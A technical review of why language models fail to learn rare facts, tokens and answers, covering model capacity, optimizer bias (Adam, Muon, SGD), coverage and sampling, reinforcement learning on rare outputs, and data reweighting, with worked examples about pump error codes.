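Two studies of further training support the idea that forgetting depends on spare capacity and on where a network stores what it has learned. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on new material and, at the same time, on text the models had generated. This almost eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity, but models that were nearly full still had to overwrite old knowledge. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their biography model on new people, its knowledge of the original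 people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the layers that store the facts.

### Whether longer training can replace size

The regression experiments suggest that longer training can't make up for too little width. When Huang and colleagues extended training from 100,000 steps to a million, networks still did no better than random features on the tasks they had failed to learn. Similarly, Gu and colleagues' small model still recalled almost none of its biographies after 16 times as much training.

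The OLMo runs support the same conclusion. The small models had far more training for their size. The smallest has about 7 million parameters, counting every weight, so 210 billion tokens would be about 30,000 per parameter, compared with about 45 for the largest. When Huang and colleagues compared models trained with the same amount of computing, so that the smaller ones saw more text, the larger models still had a lower loss on the comparison task at one example per batch.

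For the average loss on all text, longer training can replace size up to a point. Huang and colleagues start from a standard formula for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the loss that no model can remove, and A and B are constants. With unlimited text, the last term vanishes but the second remains. Huang and colleagues use exponents of about 0.46 for α and 0.51 for β. With these values, a model trained on unlimited text could match one about four times its size that was trained with the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. Beyond that ratio, no amount of text would be enough. The factor of four is sensitive to the exponents, and the formula doesn't show which parts of the text account for the difference.

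The results with fictional passages are another reason to expect size to matter. Chang and colleagues found that a passage raised the probability of the right answer more in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. The gain was about the same in versions trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, so more training hadn't made the model learn more from each exposure.

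Longer training can still help when a model has the capacity to learn the exception but hasn't seen it often enough. It can also help a model that is still on a plateau, which eventually ends if the network is large enough. A model on a plateau and a model that is too small produce similar outputs, because both predict the base rate. Zucchet and colleagues found that plateau length depended more on the data than on model size, so a larger model may learn something new partly because developers usually train larger models for longer.

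Huang and colleagues don't present their theory as a complete account of why larger models learn more. They didn't test it on models with more than 4 billion parameters or on heavily overtrained ones, although their smallest models were trained on a lot of text for their size. They also chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text. Much rarer tasks might behave differently, such as recalling an error code that appears once in a thousand batches, which is a hundred times rarer than anything they tried.

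## How the optimizer changes what is learned from rare tokens

The loss determines how strongly each batch of text pushes on a weight, and the optimizer determines how far the weight moves in response. Plain gradient descent moves weights in proportion to the push, so a rare exception can take a very long time to learn. Most language models are trained with Adam or, more recently, Muon, which both reduce this delay.

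### From gradient to update

The gradient g of a weight is the slope of the batch's loss as that weight changes. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of it:

w ← w − ηg

Gradient descent uses the same learning rate η for all weights, so in the earlier two-weight example it moves the general weight 10,000 times as far as the weight for coded logs. When each gradient comes from a random batch, the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

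Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. Leaving out some small corrections, the update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm/√v

If a gradient stays the same from step to step, m/√v is 1 or −1 however small the gradient is, so the two weights in the example would move equally far. Theorists often study sign descent, a simpler stand-in for Adam that moves every weight by η and uses the gradient only for the direction.

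Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. The gradient of a matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each linking a direction in the layer's input to a direction in its output with some strength sᵢ. Muon keeps the patterns but sets all their strengths to 1:

Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ becomes Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

If a common fact and a rare fact form separate patterns, Muon updates them equally. In practice, it uses a running sum of gradients and a fast approximation. *When and How Does Muon Precondition* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 among the recent models that use variants of Muon.

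### Infrequent words under gradient descent and Adam

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model and divided its vocabulary into groups by frequency, each covering about 10% of the text. SGD hardly reduced the training loss on the least frequent words, while Adam reduced it in every group.

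They explain the difference with a toy problem in which each class has its own weight and makes up a share π of the data. After t steps of gradient descent, the fraction of a class's error that remains is

(1 − ηπ)^t

With gradient descent at a learning rate of η = 1, a class that makes up 10% of the data loses almost all of its error in 100 steps, while one that makes up 0.01% keeps 99% of it. A much higher learning rate would make training unstable on the most common class. Sign descent avoids this slow learning on rare classes because it uses only the sign of the gradient, and a class's share of the data, π, affects only the size.

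To check that imbalance was the cause, Kunstner and colleagues introduced it into a dataset of handwritten digits. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, identified by a barcode in the corner of the image. Gradient descent learned the original digits easily but made almost no progress on the new classes, which made up half the data. Adam made progress on both. Gradient descent was slow even when every step used the full dataset, so the cause wasn't that rare classes were missing from some batches.

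*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage over SGD for both Muon and AdamW, a common version of Adam, on language, tables and images. Muon did better on some problems and AdamW on others.

Kunstner and colleagues studied rare answers, so their results bear less directly on rare contexts such as the coded logs.

### Muon and rarely mentioned people

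Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested optimizers on rare contexts in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. They trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, using biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. A few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely. SGD, Adam and Muon all reached near-perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often. On the rest, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did substantially better than Adam.

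Wang and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on ordinary web text, using Muon for some parts of the network and Adam for the rest. Earlier research suggests that models store facts in the feed-forward layers and in the value and output matrices of attention. The query and key matrices control which earlier tokens the model attends to.

| Parts trained with Muon | Validation loss after 10,000 steps |
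|---|---|
| None (all Adam) | 3.92 |
| Query and key matrices only | 3.89 |
| Value and output matrices only | 3.76 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.59 |
| All of these | 3.57 |

Using Muon only for the parts that store facts gave 94% of the full improvement. Using it only for the query and key matrices gave 9%, although they have as many parameters as the value and output matrices. In the biography test, most of the gain on rare people also came from the parts that store facts.

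A simple model of fact storage suggests why Adam falls between gradient descent and Muon. Adam rescales each weight separately, so it can treat a common fact and a rare one equally if they use different weights, but not if they have to share the same rescaling. Wang and colleagues prove that a single step of sign descent can be perfectly balanced or badly unbalanced, depending on how the network represents the facts. Muon stays balanced in either case, while gradient descent is always unbalanced. If a fifth of the facts make up 80% of the data, then once the model is nearly certain of the best-learned fact, the probability it gives the worst-learned one is almost inversely proportional to the number of facts.

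In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow a similar model through many steps. With gradient descent, the loss on a fact of frequency p after t steps is roughly proportional to 1/(pt), so a fact a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as many steps to reach the same loss. With Muon, the loss on every fact falls exponentially at the same rate.

But rarity can't fully explain Muon's success. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) studies a task in which all facts and answers are equally common, and attributes Muon's advantage there to more balanced learning of the features that together identify an answer.

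*When Does Muon Actually Win?*, a 2026 benchmark, found that Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons on the same data, but AdamW was ahead on language when both had equal training time. The standard implementation of Muon spent over half of its training time computing updates. Muon was also more sensitive to poorly chosen settings.

### Muon needs the rare case in the batch

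The theory of Li and colleagues assumes that every update uses all the data. Real updates use one batch, and if a fact isn't in the batch, there is no pattern for Muon to strengthen. For a model with just two facts and no running average, Chen and colleagues prove that the two are learned equally fast only if the batch size exceeds about

0.69 / (frequency of the rarer fact)

For a fact that makes up one example in 10,000, the threshold is a batch of about 6,900 examples. With batches of 1,000, the rare fact appears in only 9.5% of batches, and its advantage over wrong answers grows about a tenth as fast as the common fact's. This gap is still far smaller than the 10,000-fold difference in the size of the gradients. With 4 million tokens in a batch, the threshold would be about one occurrence in 5.8 million tokens, though the formula is exact only for two facts.

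Unpredictable text weakens Muon's advantage further, because even a well-trained model's gradients never settle at zero. Chen and colleagues estimate that, near the best achievable loss, Muon's learning speed is proportional to the square root of a fact's frequency. If one fact is 100 times rarer than another, Muon would then learn it 10 times more slowly, and SGD 100 times more slowly. If the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions and much larger than the signal, the average Muon update is a rescaled gradient step, with no special benefit for rare facts.

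*Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (Xie, 2026) reaches the same result and adds that Muon introduces noise of its own, which raises the lowest loss that training can reach at a given step size. On this theory, switching from Muon to a suitably tuned version of SGD late in training would be better.

### Why Adam can settle too low

*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that Adam can also give a rare token the wrong probability permanently. Each token has a score in the network's last layer, and a higher score means a higher probability. The gradient lowers a rare token's score slightly whenever the token doesn't appear and raises it a lot when it does. Under SGD, these changes balance when the token's average probability equals its true frequency.

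Adam divides each push on a token's score by √v, the recent size of the gradient. When a rare token appears, v jumps, so Adam divides the large upward push by a large number. Over the following steps v fades, and Adam divides the small downward pushes by less and less. When the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency, the downward pushes therefore outweigh the upward ones, and the score falls until the two balance at a lower probability.

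How far it falls depends on

κ = (1 − β₂) / (frequency × batch size)

This compares the number of steps between appearances with Adam's memory for gradient sizes, which is 1/(1 − β₂) steps. For a rare token that appears at regular intervals, Kar shows that the final probability is the true frequency multiplied by about

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

The multiplier is 0.771 when κ = 1 and 0.034 when κ = 10. So a token with κ = 10 ends up with about 3% of the probability it should have, which adds almost 5 bits to the loss each time it appears. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the upward and downward pushes equally.

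With β₂ = 0.95, Adam's memory is 20 steps, and the frequencies at which the bias sets in depend on the batch size:

| Tokens per batch | Frequency at which κ = 1 | Frequency at which κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 820,000 |
| 4 million | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 800 million |

With the small batches, many ordinary words would be rare enough for the model to underestimate their probability. With the large ones, the predicted probability of a token that makes up one in 82,000 would be 99.97% of its true frequency, and only extremely rare tokens would be affected. Kar therefore expects the problem to matter more in fine-tuning, where batches are often small, than in large-scale pretraining. Where the bias does occur, training on more text won't remove it. A token that makes up one in 80 million would appear almost 190,000 times in a run of 15 trillion tokens, and its predicted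 probability could still settle too low.

The formula describes a simplified version of Adam that omits the running average m. Omitting it made little difference in Kar's tests. The randomness of token arrivals mattered much more, because an unusually long gap pushes the score down further than a short gap lets it recover. In one simulation with κ near 5, tokens settled at about 3% of their true frequency, whereas the formula predicts 22%. For κ between about 0.2 and 1, the bias was slightly in the other direction.

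Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text with known probabilities. When trained using Adam with β₂ = 0.95, the model predicted the rarest tokens at a geometric mean of about 7% of their true frequency. Raising β₂ to 0.999 increased this to 94%. SGD reached 80%, a shortfall Kar attributes to unfinished training, but it fitted the true probabilities best overall. These tests ran on an ordinary processor with vocabularies of at most a few thousand tokens, and it is still unknown whether the bias is measurable in large models.

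Switching to Muon wouldn't necessarily remove the bias, because developers usually apply Muon to the inner layers and keep Adam for the output layer. Larger batches or a higher β₂ would reduce it. The bias also affects a different kind of rarity from the one in the coded logs, since a model with this bias would write the rare error code too seldom but might still predict "fault" correctly after reading that code.

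### When learning everything evenly is a cost

Gradient descent learns weak patterns slowly, which is one source of simplicity bias, and losing that bias can hurt. In one experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, each image of a digit also had a bright pixel whose position revealed the answer. SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape, while Muon came to rely more on the pixel, which would be useless on ordinary digits. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD learned it first and so relied on it more than Muon did.

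Another experiment in the same paper tested whether a model could extend a rule to new cases. Small transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, and were then tested on steps of −2. The model trained with SGD did almost as well on these as on steps of 2, which it had trained on. The model trained with Muon did poorly, apparently because it had learned each step size more separately. If the same happened with error codes, Muon might help a model learn each rare code in its training text but make it less likely to learn what a series of codes has in common. The experiment is far too small to show that this would happen, and SGD is not yet a practical alternative for training large models.

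Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, tested whether Muon's advantage on rare cases depends on what else is in the data. Their small networks had to learn three rules, which applied to 60%, 30% and 10% of the examples. Each rule combined two signals hidden among thousands of mostly irrelevant inputs. In a second version, the researchers kept the weights from the random background inputs fixed at their starting values.

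| Optimizer | Accuracy on the rarest rule | With background weights fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 55.6% | 84.9% |
| Adam | 56.0% | 88.6% |
| Muon | 67.6% | 84.4% |

Fixing some of the weights eliminated Muon's lead of about 12 points over the other optimizers (guessing would give 50%), even though the rule was still just as rare. So the lead depended on how the networks adapted to irrelevant inputs, and rarity alone can't explain it. Fixing weights also left fewer to train, which may have contributed to the change.

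Muon's errors in this task were also extremely confident. Its average log loss on new examples (using natural logarithms) was 47.97, compared with 0.627 for SGD. Giving each answer a probability of one half would produce a loss of 0.69. Zhang and Liu had selected the models for accuracy, but the model that was most accurate on the rare rule had by far the highest log loss, which is the measure pretraining uses.

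In another task, the networks could combine 17 reliable signals or use a single shortcut that worked 90% of the time in training. When the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, networks trained with Muon were right only 25% of the time, compared with 36% for SGD and 38% for Adam.

### What remains when the optimizer changes

In the noise-free model of Li and colleagues, gradient descent and Muon both eventually bring the loss on every fact to zero. Gradient descent is therefore slow to learn rare facts, but log loss does not reward leaving them unlearned. In a training run of limited length, however, a fact that would take a thousand times as long to learn may never be learned.

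*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies a square matrix of d² weights that can store at most about d² facts. Suppose d is 1,000 and the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to k^(−1.5). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, one step of SGD stores about the 10 most common facts, while one step of Muon with a large enough batch stores about 10,000. In a simplified analysis of later steps, both approach the same limit of about a million facts at comparable speeds. Both store the most common facts first, so Muon stores rarer facts than SGD early on, but the rarest facts are still missing under either optimizer when the matrix is full.

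We would expect this from the capacity account. The threshold frequency that Gu and colleagues derive is a property of the model with the lowest loss for its capacity, however training finds it, so a better optimizer can't make a fact below the threshold worth storing. It can bring a real model closer to that lowest loss, for example by reducing the interference from common examples that keeps small networks from learning tasks they could represent. In contrast, Adam itself causes Kar's bias by moving the model away from the true frequency, even though the loss is lowest there.

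Some failures also persist across optimizers for reasons other than capacity. On the hardest part of one task, Zhang and Liu tried 20 optimizer configurations, and all scored between 49.9% and 50.5%, no better than guessing. Holding the weights from irrelevant inputs fixed raised the accuracy of the three main optimizers to about 70%. For that task, limiting what the network could fit mattered far more than the choice of optimizer.

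## Rare answers to familiar prompts

Suppose many people have asked online why a pump is vibrating. Most people who reply blame a worn bearing, but one in 10,000 blames a cracked foundation. The question is familiar and nothing in it hints at the less common cause, so an exception detector can't help. A model can at best give the rare answer its true probability of 1 in 10,000. Training might instead push that probability much closer to zero.

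### Rare sentences in a language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, made an artificial language in which they could calculate it. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 others.

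The new models gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was greater for rarer sentences. Over training on 30 million sentences, the error fell at first and then levelled off above zero. When LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to sentences, such as swapping or deleting tokens, the model gave too much probability to the badly damaged sentences rather than to common ones.

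Any imperfect model underestimates log probability on average, because the average shortfall over sentences from the language is the KL divergence, which is zero only for a perfect model. The more informative results are that the error was larger for rare sentences and persisted with 30 times as much data. Length may partly explain the larger error for rare sentences, since longer sentences tend to be rarer and have more tokens on which errors can accumulate. The optimizer's bias against rare tokens may also have contributed. The study doesn't seem to have been directly replicated with large recent models, so it is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its current size.

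### How many samples it takes

Underestimating the probability of a good answer matters more when someone can draw only a few responses. Suppose the answer has a true probability of 1 in 100, but a model gives it 1 in 800, an error of 3 bits. Someone who draws 5,000 responses will almost certainly get the answer at least once, while someone who draws 50 has a 6% chance. Both also need a way to recognise the answer, such as running a program to see whether it works.

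A model has coverage of a good response if it gives that response enough probability to be found within a given number of samples. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with

Cov_N = Pr[p(response | prompt) / q(response | prompt) ≥ N]

where p is the distribution of the training data, q is the model, and the prompt and response come from the data. Despite its name, Cov_N measures what the model fails to cover, so a lower value is better. It is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, or the "uncovered share" for short.

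*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) restates a result that relates this share to the number of samples needed. If the uncovered share at N, Cov_N, is at most one half, then 2N ln(1/ε) samples are enough to bring the success rate to within Cov_N + ε of the success rate in the data. For N = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 920 samples.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a low KL divergence limits the uncovered share. For any N above e (about 2.72),

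Cov_N ≤ D(p‖q) / log(N/e)

The divergence is over whole responses, not single tokens. A response that is N times too unlikely adds log N to the average that defines the divergence, so a model with a low divergence can't have many such responses. Other responses can offset this slightly, which is why the formula has N/e instead of N.

Suppose a model's divergence is 0.01 bits per token, or 3 bits for a 300-token response. The uncovered share is then at most 35% at N = 1,000 and 16% at N = 1,000,000. For a 3,000-token response, the divergence is 30 bits and both limits exceed 100%, so they are useless. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the divergence grew with response length but the uncovered share didn't.

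### How a lower loss can come with worse coverage

The KL divergence averages over all responses, while the uncovered share counts only those that the model makes far too unlikely. Training can lower the average by slightly improving the model's predictions of many common responses, even if it makes a few rare ones much too unlikely.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a small GPT-2-style model that had to find a path through a graph. Each graph had eight layers of nodes between the start and the target. In two of the layers, the path could go through either of two nodes, one even-numbered and one odd-numbered, so there were four valid paths. In 90% of the graphs, the right path took the even node in even-numbered layers and the odd node in odd-numbered layers. In the other 10%, it did the opposite. Each graph contained a cue to which rule applied, but finding it required combining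 information from half of the nodes, which was too hard for the model to learn.

The model had first trained on a more even mixture of graphs. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture, its KL divergence fell throughout. The uncovered share fell until the model had learned both rules equally well, then rose as the model neglected the rarer one.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose the model has narrowed the choice to the two paths the rules would select but can't tell which rule applies.

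| Probability given to the common rule's path and the rare rule's path | Average log loss (bits) | Right on the first try | Right at least once in 8 tries | Uncovered share at N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 99.6% | 0% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.47 | 82% | 95.7% | 10% |

The second model predicts the base rate, so it has the lower log loss. The graphs with the rarer rule are exceptions, but without a detector their correct paths are just rare answers to a familiar prompt. The harm also depends on the number of samples, since either model would almost certainly find the correct path in 100 samples.

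In a related task with eight valid paths, Malladi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning gave the lowest log loss and the best accuracy on the first try, but fine-tuning aimed at the tail did much better when the model had eight tries.

Overfitting may also reduce coverage. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained models to control simulated robots by imitating demonstrations. As training continued, the chance of at least one success in many attempts began to fall while the average success rate was still rising. The robots became more reliable from starting positions they could already handle but lost their occasional successes from harder ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to overfitting from repeated training on a limited set of demonstrations. Language models typically see most of their pretraining text only about once, so overfitting should be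 less of a problem for them.

### Why log loss still favours coverage

Chen and colleagues generally do not expect these cases. They prove that maximum likelihood training tends towards good coverage, because a model that leaves out many responses has a high log loss.

Suppose there are 10,000 training responses and a model gives 1% of them a probability 1,000 times too low. It loses about 10 bits on each of those 100 responses, or nearly 1,000 bits in total. Shifting the missing probability to the other 9,900 responses can raise their probabilities by only about 1%, which saves about 143 bits in total. The true distribution therefore fits the data better by about 850 bits, so a training procedure that finds the best fit would not choose this model.

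A wrong model could fit the data better than the true distribution by luck, but any one model is extremely unlikely to lead by hundreds of bits. A richer set of models has more chances to include a lucky one, so the guarantee requires more data. Chen and colleagues' limit on the uncovered share has two parts, neither of which depends directly on the length of the response. One shrinks as N grows, and the other allows for responses that the training data didn't contain enough information to learn.

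The main theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution and that training finds the best fit. If the model lacks the capacity to do so, its uncovered share may depend on how closely it can approximate that distribution. The second assumption also matters. Chen and colleagues show for a simple kind of language model that a single pass of stochastic gradient descent can give worse coverage of longer responses. Limiting the size of the updates, which is loosely similar to what Adam does, removes this problem in their analysis.

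### An answer that never appears in the data

Chen and colleagues use a biased coin to show how a model can have an infinite loss but good coverage. Suppose the coin lands heads once in 10,000 tosses on average, like the replies that blame a cracked foundation. The chance of seeing no heads in 10,000 tosses is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

When that happens, the maximum likelihood model gives heads a probability of zero. Its expected log loss on future tosses is infinite, because heads will sometimes occur. Yet the uncovered share is only 1 in 10,000 for every N of 2 or more, because the model's prediction for tails is almost exactly right. If heads appears even once in the data, the model gives it a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 and nothing is uncovered. With 50,000 tosses, the chance of seeing no heads falls to 0.7%.

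A neural network's loss would be finite, but someone who needed the missing answer might still never get it. Neither the average loss nor the uncovered share measures how much a missing answer matters, so the uncovered share is just as low when that answer is the only correct diagnosis as when it is a joke.

Chen and colleagues similarly warn that a model can miss good answers when they are a minority in the data. If good answers make up 10% of the responses, a model that fails to cover 1% of all responses could be missing a tenth of the good ones. By the same arithmetic, a model that fails to cover 0.01% of responses could entirely miss an answer that makes up 1 response in 10,000.

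The rare answers a model misses can together make up a large share of replies. Suppose half of all replies are spread over 5,000 different answers, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A model that only copied the frequencies in a sample of 10,000 replies would miss about 37% of these answers, which together account for about 18% of all replies. A language model can do better by generalising to answers it hasn't seen, although LeBrun and colleagues' results suggest that it will give some of them too little probability.

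### What sampling and later training can recover

If a model gives an answer with probability q, it takes about 3/q samples to have a 95% chance of finding it. That is about 3,000 samples when q is 1 in 1,000, which may be practical, but 3 billion when q is 1 in a billion.

Reinforcement learning, a common form of training after pretraining, has the same problem. The model generates responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score is only right or wrong and the model never generates a right response, training has no right response to make more likely.

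In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this by rewarding open models only for producing one particular film quote. They used 10,000 samples to estimate each model's probability of producing it.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
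| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Only the largest model learned nothing from reinforcement learning alone. When Clay and colleagues first fine-tuned it on text that included the quote, its starting probability rose to 42.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 100%.

The starting probability that a model needs to learn a rare answer varies from task to task. On a competition mathematics problem, a model that began with a 3.9% success rate reached only about 10%, although Qwen2-7B had started lower on the quote and learned it almost perfectly. Giving the model partial credit for correct steps raised its success rate on the problem to 92%. So later training can make a rarely sampled answer common if the scoring rewards progress towards it. However, a version of the model that Clay and colleagues had trained to avoid the right answer earned more partial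 credit over time but still got the answer right in none of 128 samples. These experiments used only one quote and one problem, so they are more useful as illustrations of the mechanism than as measurements of it.

Outputs with very different probabilities can all score 0% in a test. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore asks whether a model can produce a complete solution often enough for one to appear in the available number of samples. In Qu's experiments, small models that could reliably carry out every step of a task still failed to improve through reinforcement learning when they never sampled a complete solution. Reinforcement learning became effective after a modest amount of training on complete solutions.

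Drawing many samples can also make coverage look better than it is. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) warns that a model may eventually guess the right answer when there are few possible answers. If a problem has 1,000 possible answers, a model guessing at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries.

Reinforcement learning can also remove rare answers that a model could already give. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed a model as it learned to solve arithmetic puzzles that have several solutions. On puzzles it could solve throughout, the model found an average of 56% of the possible kinds of solution at training step 50, but only 29% at step 275. With 320 samples per puzzle, it solved none of the puzzles it had missed at step 50.

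## Changing the data or the loss so that exceptions are learned

A model with limited capacity should learn an exception when the gain from detecting it justifies the capacity the detector uses. Developers can try to increase the gain by making the exception more frequent in the training text or by weighting it more heavily in the loss. They can also try to reduce the capacity the detector needs. Each attempt tests the capacity account, which predicts roughly how large a change is needed.

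### Discarding facts to learn more of them

Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on text that included 1.28 million invented biographies. The model recalled almost none of them, even when they made up 30% of the text. Raising their share further would have lowered the model's general accuracy too much. At 30%, its accuracy on five general tests was already 2.09% lower than without any biographies, and Gu and colleagues had set 2% as the largest acceptable drop.

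They then discarded a random part of the biographies and repeated the remaining ones more often.

| Biographies kept | Recall on the full set | Approximate recall on those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | near zero | near zero |
| 56.25% | 39.81% | 71% |
| 50% | 37.46% | 75% |
| 25% | 23.53% | 94% |

If S biographies fill a fixed share of the text, each one's frequency is proportional to 1/S. Discarding half of them doubles the frequency of the rest, which can lift them above the threshold. Keeping 56.25% of the biographies instead of 62.5% made each remaining one only 11% more frequent, but recall rose from near zero to about 40%. This is strong evidence for a threshold, because if a model simply learned more from a more varied collection, discarding biographies would have lowered recall.

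The drawback is that the model can't recall the discarded biographies. A larger model might have learned the whole set, so the best mixture for a small model can be poor for a large one. Gu and colleagues also warn that someone who tests a collection on a small model may wrongly conclude that it is useless.

Discarding data affects error codes differently. If a developer randomly drops half of the logs that contain error codes and repeats the other half twice as often, each code stays as frequent as before, but the model has fewer distinct examples to learn from. To make one code more frequent this way, the developer would have to drop other codes entirely.

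### Shorter statements of the same facts

Gu and colleagues' second remedy is to keep every fact but state it in fewer words. They started with Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people and ten paraphrases of each, then added short records that gave only a person's name, birth date and occupation. Biographical text, including the records, stayed at 10% of the training mixture. They used this mixture to continue training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

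When the records added 10% to the length of the biographical text, the model learned about 4 times as many facts as without them. When they added 30%, it learned about 20 times as many. Gu and colleagues estimate that these additions made each fact roughly two and three times as frequent, respectively. Those estimates would be consistent with records about a tenth as long as a biography. At that length, adding 10% more tokens doubles the number of mentions while making the text 1.1 times as long, so each fact becomes 2/1.1, or 1.8, times as frequent. Adding 30% quadruples the mentions, so each fact becomes 4/1.3, or 3.1, times as frequent.

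The multiples are large partly because the model learned so few facts at first. The records also leave out most of each biography. Because the total share stayed fixed, adding 30% in records cut the frequency of the omitted details to 77% of what it had been.

In all these experiments, biographical text made up at least a tenth of the mixture. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the pretraining text of OLMo 2, an open model. A threefold increase may not be enough to bring a fact up to the threshold if it starts much further below it.

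*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) supports the case for discarding data. Its method uses only the training loss to choose which data to keep, limiting the number of facts in the training data and making their frequencies more equal. A 110-million-parameter model trained on the selected part of Wikipedia memorized 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as the same-sized model trained on all of it. It memorized about as many as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full text.

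Ye and colleagues also show that accuracy on facts falls below what capacity allows whenever the training data contain more information than the model can hold. The theorem of Gu and colleagues for equally frequent facts doesn't rule this out. It gives the number of bits the best model stores, but the model could use those bits to store only part of each of many facts, and half of a birth date is not enough to answer correctly.

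### Finding hard examples automatically

Developers may not know which examples a model will neglect. To find them, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, first trained a small model of 70 million parameters on a third of a collection of 262,000 mathematics problems. They recorded its loss on each problem at five points during training, then used a clustering algorithm to separate the problems it learned early from those on which its loss stayed high. When they fine-tuned four larger models, they included the high-loss problems, about 38% of the total, more often.

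Accuracy on six mathematics tests rose by up to 18% in relative terms, with either AdamW or Muon as the optimizer. Repeating the same number of random problems made almost no difference, and repeating easy ones made the model worse. So the benefit came from changing the mixture, not from the additional training steps.

Rephrased versions of the hard problems helped less than exact copies, although using both worked best. The description-length account would predict that varied examples help more, because exact copies also reward a model for memorizing them. But only about half of the rephrased problems still counted as hard, so the comparison was not fair. The experiment also provides little evidence about very rare cases, because the hard problems already had a combined share of 38%, which would rise only to 55% if each appeared twice.

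Giving hard examples extra weight can slow pretraining. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) tested this on a small GPT-2 model trained on web text. Learning sped up the most when the extra weight was applied for the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps. Applying it for longer reduced the benefit or even slowed training. The paper's explanation is that a token can have a high loss because it requires a rare, useful skill or because it is noise, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

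For fine-tuning, *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite: giving more weight to easy examples so that a model keeps more of what it already knows. Training on hard examples may teach a model more but can also change it more.

### Making one answer count 100 times

A developer who does know what matters could give it more weight in the loss. As explained earlier, though, extra weight on an outcome distorts the best forecast. If every "fault" counts w times as much as "no fault" and the true probability of a fault is p, the best forecast is

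r = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 100 and p = 1%, a base-rate model would output a chance of about 50% after every log. If a plant inspected its pumps whenever the forecast exceeded 20%, it would do a million inspections for a million logs and find nothing wrong in 990,000 of them.

The developer can correct the forecast afterwards by dividing each answer's probability by its weight and rescaling:

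p = r / (r + w(1 − r))

This turns 50% back into 1%. The false alarms disappear, but the model is again predicting the base rate. The weighting helps only if the model has also learned to detect the code.

The weighting makes the detector more worthwhile, but by much less than a factor of 100. A model that already gives "fault" a probability of 50% has a loss of only 1 bit when a fault occurs, instead of 6.64 bits. With the weight applied, the gain from the detector rises about 15-fold.

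Weighting the context works better. If every log with the error code counts 100 times, whichever answer follows, the gain rises about 90-fold. A model that still couldn't detect the code would predict about 2% for every log, so it would raise few false alarms. Once it could detect the code, its forecasts would need no correction.

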